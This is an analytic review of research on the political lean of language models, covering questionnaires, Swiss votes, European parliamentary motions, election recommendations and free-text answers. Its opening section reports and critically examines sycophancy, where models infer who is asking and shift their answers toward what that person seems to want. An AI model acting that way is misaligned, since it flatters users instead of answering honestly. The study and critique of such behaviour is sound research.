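Even a model that responds to the content of every statement may be sycophantic, meaning that it infers who is asking and gives the answer that person seems to want. Post-training probably encourages sycophancy, because human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that sycophancy accounts for part of the measured lean.

In April 2026, researchers tested six models from five developers: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The models answered the Political Compass test, a Pew Research Center quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans, for which the answers of Democrats and Republicans are known. When given no information about the user, all six models leaned left on all three sets of questions.

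The researchers then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most, this time adding identity cues such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence beginning "As a progressive Democrat". The questions and options stayed the same. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses in total.

| Who is asking | Survey questions on which the models answered more like Democrats | How often the models expected the asker to want the Democratic answer |
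|---|---|---|
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| No information | 70–77% | 75% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative cue lowered the share of Democratic-leaning answers by between 28 and 62 percentage points, depending on the model. All six models ended up closer to Republicans on most of the survey questions. On the Political Compass statements, five of the six crossed to the right of the midpoint, while GPT-4o moved toward it but stayed on the left. The cue, one short sentence about the user, moved the models further than any rewording in the earlier experiments.

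Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the models moved eight times as far to the right for a conservative as to the left for a progressive. The direction is the same in every model, but the ratio is unreliable because it comes from dividing by a very small shift. When the researchers ran the questions four times, the average shift toward Democrats was about zero, so the ratio had no stable value.

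The models also had much less room to move left. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive cue raised the share from about 74% to 89%, or 58% of the way to the maximum. The conservative cue lowered it to about 29%, or 61% of the way to zero. By this measure, the models followed both cues about equally well. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling could explain the asymmetry, but they think the default prompt has already pushed the models toward that ceiling.

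Their most direct evidence is in the last column of the table. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked each model which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no information about the user, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When the models were separately asked to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format. On this account, a model given a questionnaire infers that a left-leaning academic sent it and answers accordingly.

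Other results from the same study fit this account less well. The models rated the unnamed asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint. If they thought such a person wanted the Democratic answer, they may simply have been naming the answer they considered right.

Törnberg and Schimmel also tried askers with no stated politics, including an "ordinary American" and a retiree who got a survey in the mail. On average, the lean moved about 7% as much for these askers as it did for the conservative Republican. It should have shrunk much more if it were mainly flattery of an imagined academic. GPT-5 moved the most, about a fifth as much for each of these askers as for the Republican, so sycophancy toward an imagined researcher may be a larger part of its score.

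The models that leaned furthest left without a cue also moved furthest right for the conservative (r = 0.80). Törnberg and Schimmel read this correlation as a sign of accommodation, because they would expect a model with a fixed left-wing ideology to resist the cue.

This doesn't follow, because the starting position is part of both quantities. Suppose one model starts at −6 and another at −2, and both score +4 when answering a conservative. The model further to the left moved ten points and the other moved six, even if neither was flattering anyone at the start. When starting and final positions are unrelated and equally spread out, this arithmetic alone produces a correlation of about 0.71. With only six models, a correlation of 0.80 is not distinguishable from 0.71, and it falls just short of the usual threshold for differing from zero.

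A fairer comparison uses the study's figures for each model on the 30 partisan questions, where the starting lean correlates at 0.83 with the distance moved but at only 0.55 with the final position. The models furthest to the left did not resist the cue, which counts against one rival explanation. But six models and a correlation of 0.55 are not enough to show that the default lean was sycophantic.

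Törnberg and Schimmel write that "the baseline left-lean is real", in the sense that every model they tested answers more like Democrats under the usual prompt. They object to reading the score as a fixed trait, and the experiment supports that objection. It also makes the similarity across models more specific. The models give similar answers when given no information about the user, and they also move right when a user claims to be a conservative.

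### Where people land

Twenty-five of 26 models fall in one quadrant, where an even spread would put six or seven. There is no reason to expect an even spread, though, because the lines between the quadrants depend on which statements the test's makers chose and how they weighted them, and the centre need not match the average voter's views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* adds that the makers do not appear to have substantially revised the statements since 2001, although public opinion has shifted on many of the subjects.

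Some of the test's statements now attract very little support, such as that one's own race has many superior qualities, that people with serious inheritable disabilities should be barred from having children, and that nobody can feel naturally homosexual. Rejecting any of these moves a respondent toward the libertarian end, and agreeing that governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public moves them left. A person with quite conventional opinions can therefore collect many points toward the libertarian left. All 16 models in Unslop.run's experiment, including Grok, gave the same answers on race, eugenics and misleading businesses, so these statements push them all toward the same corner.

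In *why we made the political coordinates test* (2016), CelebrityTypes accused the established alternative of using leading questions to steer people toward left-libertarianism. CelebrityTypes was promoting its own product, and Röttger and colleagues point out that the site offering the Political Coordinates Test also has a quiz on which Greek god you resemble. Rozado gave both tests to his 24 models. Their average on the left–right axis was left of centre on both, but about half as far on the Political Coordinates Test (1.1 standard deviations, measured against the spread between models) as on the Political Compass (2.1).

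There is little data on human test-takers, but it shows the same pattern. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) recruited 100 people, sorted them into four groups by their answers to moral questions and had them respond to the Political Compass statements. All four group averages were in the libertarian-left quadrant, between −3.0 and −4.4 on the economic axis and between −2.3 and −4.2 on the social axis. Rozado's 24 models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis, within the range of the human groups, and −4.2 on the social axis, at the libertarian end of that range.

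The other figures come from a forum for fans of racing games. In *The GTPlanet Political Compass* (2020), a member plotted the results that 58 others had posted. Thirty-two of them (55%) were on the libertarian left and 17 on the libertarian right, so 84% were in the libertarian half of the map.

Neither group represents the public, and people who post their quiz results online may well be more libertarian than most. But if the forum's 55% were typical of test-takers, about 14 of Sakhawat and colleagues' 26 models would land in the quadrant just by resembling them. That is about twice what an even spread predicts, but still far below the actual 25. Many forum members also scored on the libertarian right, where the audit's first round found no models. The test may therefore explain much of why the models score as libertarian, but it explains less of their agreement on economics.

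A better questionnaire would help settle how large the lean is. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared the Political Compass with political statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used and documented for decades. They rephrased and reversed every statement, combined each version with ten ways of asking, and collected 88,110 responses from 11 models. Nearly all the responses were free text, which a trained classifier sorted as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

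For each side of politics they calculated net agreement, the share of statements a model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with. The lean is then:

lean = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) ÷ 2

The result runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its net agreement with the left is 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its net agreement with the right is −0.2. Its lean is (−0.2 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = −0.3. A model that agrees with everything or disagrees with everything scores zero, so neither pattern is counted as a political lean.

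None of the 11 models was clearly on the right by this measure, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. The Political Compass especially exaggerated the lean of GPT-3.5 and the cultural lean of both Mistral models. The models furthest to the left were only about halfway to the corner of the map. The two questionnaires ranked about 85% of pairs of models in the same left-to-right order on economic questions and 80% on cultural ones. The models were already old when the study appeared, and the researchers discarded about a third of the responses because the classifier had low confidence in how to label them, so the exact size of the leans may not carry over to current systems.

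Faulborn and colleagues give an example of how much the phrasing matters. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with the World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since many voters hold both opinions, but a test that included only one of the statements would rate the model as left-wing or right-wing on welfare depending on which one it used.

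On the scale built from World Values Survey items, the position of the centre still depends on which statements were chosen. Törnberg and Schimmel avoid this problem by comparing models' answers with those of real Americans, although the American answers date from 2017 to 2021. All six models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of the 1,540 questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 most partisan ones.

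## Comparisons with real parties, parliaments and referendums

Some researchers place models among real parties and politicians, so that a parliament or an electorate, rather than a quiz's makers, sets the political centre. Their results mostly confirm that models resemble one another, but put them closer to the centre than the Political Compass does. The results differ on whether the lean persists when a model has to decide on an actual proposal.

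### The Swiss parliament as a yardstick

The most detailed comparison, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), used Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application whose 2023 edition asks 75 policy questions, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Politicians answer the questions too, including 184 elected members of the National Council from the six major parties. From left to right, these are the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, The Centre, the Liberals and the Swiss People's Party.

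Barmettler gave the questions to 72 models in German, with the arguments for and against each proposal. He kept 66 models and excluded the rest mainly because they refused too often. He also left out eight questions about dividing a budget because their format didn't suit the analysis, which removed some of the topics that split left and right most sharply.

He then built a map from the politicians' answers alone, using a statistical method that finds the combinations of questions that best separate the politicians. The main axis put the parties in their usual order. All 66 models fell in one narrow region to the left of the parliament's average, and the middle of the cluster was nearest to the Green Liberals and The Centre. The models varied less along the main axis than the members of four of the six parties did.

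Comparisons with individual parties place the models somewhat further left. Models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the Swiss People's Party. However, eight leading models scored only four percentage points higher with the Social Democrats than with The Centre, so they were clearly far from the right but only slightly closer to the left than to the middle.

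The agreement score converts "yes" to 100, "rather yes" to 75, "rather no" to 25 and "no" to 0, and then compares two respondents question by question:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference ÷ 100²)

An invented example with four questions shows how it behaves.

| Question | Model | Politician | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes (100) | rather yes (75) | 25 | 625 |
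| 2 | rather yes (75) | rather yes (75) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | rather no (25) | rather yes (75) | 50 | 2,500 |
| 4 | no (0) | no (0) | 0 | 0 |

The average squared difference is 781, which gives an agreement of 92.2%. Yet the two respondents gave the same answer to only two of the four questions and took opposite sides on one.

Barmettler took one leading model from each of 19 families and found that pairs of them agree at 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for pairs of politicians from the same party. Under the score's formula, the average squared difference between two models is about 770, roughly a third smaller than the 1,140 between two party colleagues. Because the score compares answers one by one, this is stronger evidence of homogeneity than a shared quadrant.

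Some of the closeness could come from a shared style of answering. Two respondents who stick to "rather yes" and "rather no" are never more than 50 points apart on a question, which raises their measured agreement even when they take opposite sides. Politicians campaign on clear positions and may choose the outer options more often.

Barmettler found nothing that predicts where a model falls within the cluster. Open and closed models had similar positions, as did Chinese and Western ones, which counts against the claim that models reflect their creators' ideology, at least when the questions are in German. In 12 pairs of older and newer models, six pairs shifted in one direction and six in the other. This last test is weak because it had only about a 39% chance of detecting a drift in which three-quarters of pairs shifted the same way.

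### Forty-eight referendums

Swiss citizens vote on national proposals four times a year, after receiving an official booklet with a summary, background and the arguments of both sides. Barmettler gave nine leading models the booklets for 48 votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. His main comparison uses only the German summaries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer for 98% of these, leaving eight models from eight developers. He counted how often each model's vote matched each party's official recommendation.

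The ranking of the parties changed. Five of the eight models agreed most with The Centre, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most with the Green Liberals. Average agreement with The Centre was 22 points higher than with the Social Democrats, whereas on Smartvote it had been four points lower. Across the six parties, all eight models' agreement tilted less to the left than before. If each model had been equally likely to shift either way, the chance of all eight shifting in the same direction would have been 1 in 128.

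A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict how far its votes favoured the left (a correlation of −0.25). This is only weak evidence against questionnaires. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and the models' positions on Smartvote varied so little that any relationship would be hard to detect.

Models that the questionnaire had placed close together voted differently in the referendums. Llama 4 Maverick approved 65% of the proposals and Grok 4.20 approved 6%, so they must have disagreed on at least 28 of the 48. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of the Swiss electorate 47 times, and Grok did so 29 times.

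For some models, the language of the question also changed the answer. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral Large did so on only 50%. Mistral approved 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the questions in Romansh, so that figure is less certain. These shifts did not match the real voting differences between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons.

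Barmettler warns of a "diversity illusion". The models come from five countries and include both open and closed ones, but on Smartvote they converge on one position, so a user who switches between them gains little political variety. He argues that if such models influence voters, they will all do so in the same direction. He adds that 67% of Smartvote's users have said it influenced their vote, and that the margin was under three points in eight of the 48 referendums.

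The Smartvote results fit this argument well, but the referendum results fit it much less well, because Llama and Grok would have given a Swiss voter opposite advice more than half the time.

### Why the votes and the questionnaire differ

Barmettler's main explanation is that models endorse progressive principles in the abstract but become less supportive when a specific bill involves costs and trade-offs. However, his two instruments do not separate principles from policies so cleanly, since the Smartvote item on a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is already a specific policy. The Smartvote prompts also included counterarguments, while the referendum summaries did not, and adding both sides' arguments to the referendum prompts changed few votes. So if concreteness explains the shift, the cause must be something in the bills themselves, such as their budgets, rather than exposure to opposing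 arguments.

A related explanation is aversion to change. Left-wing parties recommend voting yes on new proposals more often, so a model that rejects nearly everything will look closer to the centre and the right. Suppose the Social Democrats recommend a yes on 30 of the 48 proposals and The Centre on 20. A model that always votes no would then agree with the Social Democrats on 18 proposals and with The Centre on 28, whatever the proposals are about.

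Grok and Mistral come close to this. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote. Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. But none of the other six models had an approval rate significantly different from 50%, so their shift toward the centre must have another explanation, or at least come from a subtler form of caution.

Reducing four answers to two can also, in principle, reverse the order of the parties, although Barmettler argues that it only lowers agreement overall. For example, a model might answer "rather yes" to four questions. One party answers "rather yes" twice and "rather no" twice, which gives 87.5% agreement on the four-point scale. Another answers "rather yes" three times and "no" once, which gives 85.9%. If the answers are reduced to yes and no, the first party matches the model on two questions and the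 second on three, so the second ranks higher. This alone seems unlikely to have turned a four-point lead for the Social Democrats into a 22-point deficit, but it could have contributed.

The most serious problem is that the models may have memorised the results. Their training text probably included news coverage of many of these referendums, and GPT-5.4's 47 matches out of 48 are suspiciously high. Barmettler compared votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in the match with the public's choice. But only eight votes were held after the release of Command A and of Llama 4 Maverick, and even fewer after the release of newer models. Llama's match fell from 75% to 62.5%, but with so few votes, this drop could be due to chance.

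He also argues that memorised outcomes could not explain the move toward centrist parties, because knowing who won doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But if a model votes for the winning side, its agreement with each party equals the share of referendums in which that party backed the winner, and centrist parties probably do so more often than parties at either end. GPT-5.4's agreement with The Centre is almost the same thing as The Centre's success rate. Memorised outcomes can't explain Grok's votes, which often went against the majority, or Mistral's different answers in different languages.

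Deference to the government would produce a similar pattern. DeepSeek V3.2 matched the Federal Council's recommendation on 89.1% of the votes and The Centre's on 88.4%. These figures are too close to show which of the two the model was following, though Barmettler reads the similarity as a sign of centrism.

The experiment shows that a left-of-centre questionnaire score poorly predicts how a model will vote on a bill. The reason is unclear. A better test would present the same policy to each model as both a general question and a ballot proposal, using only votes that took place after the model's training ended.

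### Motions in three parliaments

In January 2026, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues also used concrete decisions and still found the lean. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, they collected motions that members of parliament had voted on in three countries.

| Country | Motions or initiatives | Period | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 2022–2024 | 15 |
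| Norway | 10,584 | 2018–2024 | 9 |
| Spain | 2,480 | 2016–2025 | 10 |

This is far more material than any questionnaire offers, and it reduces the bias that can come from someone choosing the statements. The researchers removed the introductory passages, which often contain persuasive language, and gave the models only the proposed action. The models had to answer "for" or "against", though for Spain they could also abstain, as members of the Spanish Congress can. The researchers tested eight general models, one Norwegian model and one Spanish model.

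In all three countries, the models voted most like left-wing, green and social-democratic parties. They agreed least with conservative and far-right ones, such as the Party for Freedom in the Netherlands, the Progress Party in Norway and Vox in Spain. The Norwegian and Spanish models followed the same pattern. Rewording the instruction changed some votes, especially for the smaller models, but not the overall pattern.

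Chen and colleagues also placed models and parties on the same political map. Political scientists regularly rate European parties from 0 to 10 on an economic scale and on a cultural one, which runs from green and libertarian to traditional and authoritarian. The researchers worked out a formula that predicts these ratings from the parties' votes and applied it to the models' votes. The models were close to the progressive parties in Norway and between the moderate left and the centre in Spain.

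The Dutch result is odd because it conflicts with both the study's own summary of the models as culturally liberal and their libertarian scores on the Political Compass. The models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic scale, near the middle, and about 5 to 6 on the cultural scale, where the Dutch progressive parties score 1 or 2. These scores put the models near moderate or mildly traditional parties such as the Christian Democrats.

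Inconsistent voting may explain part of this, since it would pull models toward the middle, as incoherent answers do on the Political Compass. Most of the models in the study had seven to nine billion parameters, and the two exceptions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are also old. Several models often had low certainty in their answers. Direct agreement with parties is probably the safer measure, and it shows the left lean more clearly.

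It has a weakness similar to the one in the Swiss referendums, because some of the models strongly favored one of the two answers. A model that supports nearly every motion will resemble whichever parties support the most motions, and in the Netherlands those may well be left-wing opposition parties. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same ordering appears in three parliaments, where different parties governed during the periods covered. Still, a tendency to say yes could make a model look left-wing in this study, just as a tendency to say no could make it look centrist in the Swiss one.

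A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only the supposed author of each motion. The prompt attributed each motion to every party in turn, and the researchers measured how much the model's support changed compared with a prompt that named no party. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named and 540 when the same motions are attributed to the Party for Freedom, its score for that party is −6%.

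Support dropped most clearly for right-wing parties, including the mainstream conservatives in Norway and Spain as well as the far right. The drops were especially large for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Increases for left-wing parties were smaller and less regular, and some models' reactions had little to do with ideology. Llama 2, for example, became more supportive when almost any party was named, and Mistral 7B became less supportive of motions from nearly every Norwegian party.

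Readers can learn something about a motion's purpose from a party's name, and human politicians also react to it. But the drop is lopsided, and a questionnaire that never mentions a party would miss it.

University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a result between the Swiss and the parliamentary findings. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave several widely used models a candidate test from the 2022 Danish general election. The models were centrist or left of centre, and all tended to favour certain parties.

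### Choosing a party or a candidate

In other experiments, models chose between competing programmes or politicians. *LLMs’ Leaning in European Elections* (2025) found that several models leaned left in simulated European elections. Later that year, a group from the start-up Foaster had six models vote in elections in eight countries. ENSAE, the French statistics school where members of the group had studied, describes the study in *When our students use LLMS to reinvent political analysis* (2025). It says that the models judged hundreds of policy proposals without being told whose they were, and that the study showed a political gap between AI models and citizens.

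The six models also wrote their own policies, and Wombatech's *If Algorithms Ruled the World* presents a selection. Some are firmly left-wing on economics, such as Mistral's 5% annual tax on wealth above $10 million. Grok 4 proposed scrapping all non-essential rules on AI development. Several policies would greatly extend surveillance. GPT-5 proposed a centre that combines tax, customs, prison and financial data in real time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a border watched by autonomous drones. The selection favours radical and strange ideas, so we can't tell from it how common such proposals are.

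Models can also converge for reasons other than a shared lean. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI profiles of invented voters during Japan's February 2026 election. They varied the voters' sex, region and policy views and collected 36,300 answers. Of the eleven parties on the ballot, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views.

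The profiles stated the voters' views, so the advice is weak evidence of the models' default positions. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that the researchers attribute the result to the information the models could access. If so, rival models can give the same political advice simply because they rely on the same sources.

Two models split most sharply over the American midterm elections. On 21 October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races. Convovo told the models to give one name without hedging and let them search the web. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports the results for three answers per race. GPT chose a Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate (97%), and Grok chose a Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%). GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times. The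 two models agreed in fewer than 10% of the races, according to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026).

These percentages show which side a model favours, but not how far it leans. A model that slightly prefers the Democrat in every race will choose the Democrat every time, and so will a model with extreme left-wing views. Grok can therefore score near the economic centre of the Political Compass, as some of its recent versions do, and still recommend Republicans almost always.

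The models' searches may also have influenced their choices, since IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) describes stark differences in their sources and search patterns. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. Convovo changed two things at once, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of searching.

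OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, which does not reflect how people use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. Convovo's head, Tapan Parikh, later got them to answer with simple prompts, and their recommendations largely matched the earlier ones.

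## Open-ended answers, writing tasks and users' ratings

People usually ask a chatbot about an issue such as the death penalty or a tax and read a few paragraphs in reply. Few ask it to tick one of four boxes or name a candidate. A reply can lean without openly taking a side, through which arguments it includes, which come first and how much space each gets. Studies of free text mostly find the same left lean as the questionnaires, but also large differences in how one-sided the answers are.

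### One side or both

In June 2026, the Washington Post published "Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them". Its journalists asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

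| Model | Developer | Only left-leaning arguments | Answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% | 21 |
| Arya | Gab | 50% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% | 2 |

The Post labelled 180 answers, 30 per model, so each answer accounts for 3.3 percentage points of a model's results. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini come from different developers and differed greatly in how often they gave one-sided answers, with 25 from GPT-5.5, 13 from Claude and two from Gemini. Of these 40 answers, 39 leaned left, and the only right-leaning one came from GPT-5.5.

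GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory, which was that it could strengthen the economy.

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still leaned left more often than right. On trans rights it presented only the right-leaning side, which is Elon Musk's public position.

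Arya's result is harder to reconcile with earlier evidence, since Brookings had found it the most conservative of seven chatbots on the Political Compass. The Decoder reports that Arya argued for the left twelve times as often as for the right. That ratio is impossible with 15 left-leaning answers, so the Post probably meant twelve more answers, or 15 against three. Even so, a chatbot that its maker advertises as conservative argued for the left more often than for the right. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, but the Post's questions and instructions could also explain the result.

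The instructions affected the answers. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, without using the first person and without giving "the essay" a title. Thirty words leave little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions in stages.

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
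|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Rerunning the test with the Post's own instructions gave results similar to the Post's, including 38.0% for Claude, so a different scoring method does not explain the drop. The word limit explains much of it. The word "essay" may explain some of the rest, because essays usually argue for one side, although the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

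A question is "fringe" if one of its two answers has little support even in the party associated with that answer. Few Republicans want to conquer other countries for their resources, for example, so a model that opposes this is not taking the Democrats' side. The author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

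The percentages are consistent with 30 questions with five answers each, and 19 questions after the exclusion. If so, the 11 excluded questions produced 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers and all 14 of Claude's. Excluding them makes sense for a test of fairness between positions that many voters hold. But the author chose the rule after seeing the Post's results and thinks the newspaper gave Donald Trump political ammunition, so it would be good for someone without a stake in the outcome to repeat the exercise.

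An answer can present both sides and still clearly favour one. To detect this, the author had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the remaining answers again. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of its answers, although it failed to present the right-leaning case properly in only 21.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a left preference in 29.5% of its answers and gave the right-leaning case substantive consideration in all of them. On a broader measure that also considered evidence and framing, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers and 15.8% of Claude's were at least slightly left of centre. The rest of Claude's answers were judged even-handed or close to it.

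So the Post's 80% greatly overstates how often a ChatGPT user would get only one side, but ChatGPT still leans left under better test conditions. When GPT-5.5 gave only one side on the 19 mainstream questions, it chose the left about five times as often as the right. The gap between the developers also remains, and is wider in relative terms. Both companies responded to the Post. Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, and OpenAI said ChatGPT is objective by default (Vivek, *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*).

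### How much weight each argument gets

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, examined the emphasis within answers much more closely. They tested eight models from seven developers, four American and three Chinese, on 28 neutrally worded questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, legalise cannabis or subsidise journalism. Each model was asked every question five times under each of five word limits, from 50 to 1,000 words, and five times without a limit. This produced 6,645 answers, excluding 75 refusals.

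The researchers compared the answers with 243 arguments for and against, which a professional debater had written for an earlier dataset. Nineteen of the questions set libertarian arguments against authoritarian ones, and nine set left-wing arguments against right-wing ones (two did both). Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked whether each answer asserted an argument, mentioned it only to dismiss it, or left it out. It agreed with two human annotators slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

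Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured the weight of an argument in three ways:

- Coverage is how often a model asserts the argument. If it does so in four of five runs, the value is 0.8. Arguments that an answer mentions only to dismiss them don't count.
- Priority is whether the argument survives when space is short. An argument that appears in at least three of five runs at every limit from 50 to 200 words gets three points. One that manages this at only some of those limits gets two, one that turns up only occasionally gets one, and one that never appears gets none.
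- Elaboration is the share of an answer's words that develop the argument. If 30 words of a 200-word answer are about deterrence, its value is 0.15. When a clause makes two arguments at once, each gets half of the words.

For each measure, they calculated a "tilt" by counting left-wing or libertarian arguments as positive and right-wing or authoritarian ones as negative. A model that treated all the arguments alike would still score above zero, because the list has 41 left-wing arguments and 36 right-wing ones, a difference of 5 out of 77, or about 0.065. The researchers therefore use a baseline of +0.063 on the economic axis and +0.040 on the social axis, and only a model's distance from the baseline is evidence of a lean.

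| Model | Coverage, economic | Priority, economic | Priority, social | Elaboration, economic | Elaboration, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.162 | +0.157 | +0.305 | +0.373 | +0.276 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.102 | +0.116 | +0.322 | +0.314 | +0.175 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.179 | +0.159 | +0.230 | +0.280 | +0.141 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | +0.167 | +0.174 | +0.251 | +0.278 | +0.254 |
| Kimi K3 | +0.181 | +0.146 | +0.272 | +0.254 | +0.161 |
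| GLM-5.2 | +0.121 | +0.099 | +0.274 | +0.202 | +0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.075 | +0.055 | +0.202 | +0.191 | +0.113 |
| Grok 4 | −0.048 | +0.026 | +0.261 | +0.098 | +0.185 |

The table gives distances from the baseline, and positive numbers mean left or libertarian. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan report that all eight models fall in the libertarian-left quadrant on all three measures, which is true if the map is centred at zero. If it is centred at the baseline, which seems fairer, Grok 4 is slightly on the right for economic coverage. On the other two economic measures, Grok 4 leans left by less than one standard deviation across runs. The other seven models lean left by more than that on both.

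Grok 4 had almost the same profile in Sakhawat and colleagues' audit. One method forces a choice between four options and the other counts words in free text, yet both place the model close to neutral on economics and libertarian on social questions. This agreement supports the questionnaire better than another questionnaire could.

The order of the arguments mostly shows the same lean. The first argument in an answer was libertarian 62.5% of the time and left-wing 57.3% of the time, though for Grok 4 and Qwen the left-wing figure was not clearly above half. The models dismissed the opening argument in 9.6% of cases when it was authoritarian and 2.0% when it was libertarian.

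Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the most balanced model in the Post's test, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash has the largest social tilt on priority and the second-largest economic tilt on elaboration. Google may have made the newer model more even-handed. But a single model could also produce both results if it reliably mentions both sides and then writes more about one, because a test that only checks whether both sides appear would give it a perfect score.

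These tilts don't show that the models treat the arguments unfairly, because some arguments are better than others. For example, the list includes the claims that the death penalty saves the state money and that it wastes resources. A model that follows the evidence on costs has to give more weight to one of them. The study does not assess which arguments are sound. The economic results also come from only nine questions, all in English.

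The instructions differed from the Post's only in the number of words. They kept the line about the essay's title even when there was no word limit. If that line pushes models toward arguing for one side, the tilts may be larger than in an ordinary conversation. But the line can't easily explain why seven of the eight models tilt toward the same side on economics and all eight do on social questions.

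### What readers notice

Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer studied whether readers see models' answers as slanted. They showed Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions without saying which model had written them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 head-to-head ratings of the models.

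*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, readers perceived a left slant in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Since Democrats also perceived it, Republican suspicion of technology companies is probably not the only explanation.

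Answers about the death penalty show what readers reacted to. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolition promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated its answer as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides, and readers rated its answer as neutral. They rated an Amazon model's answer as fairly right-leaning, so the method can detect a slant in either direction.

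Readers rated OpenAI's models as the most left-slanted, with about four times the slant of Google's. xAI's models ranked second, while Google's and DeepSeek's were on average indistinguishable from neutral. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports a repeat of the study with models available by late summer 2025. Readers rated Grok as the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model they did not place noticeably on the left.

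Grok's place at the top is odd, since it is usually the model closest to the centre, or to the right of it, on the Political Compass. The choice of questions may explain part of this, because the study asked about subjects such as transgender rights and birthright citizenship, while Grok differs from other models mainly on taxes and markets. Grok's style could also contribute, since a short, firm answer probably seems more slanted than a long one with the same conclusion. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study, Grok 4 wrote the shortest answers when it had no word limit, averaging 181 words, compared with 441 for Kimi K3.

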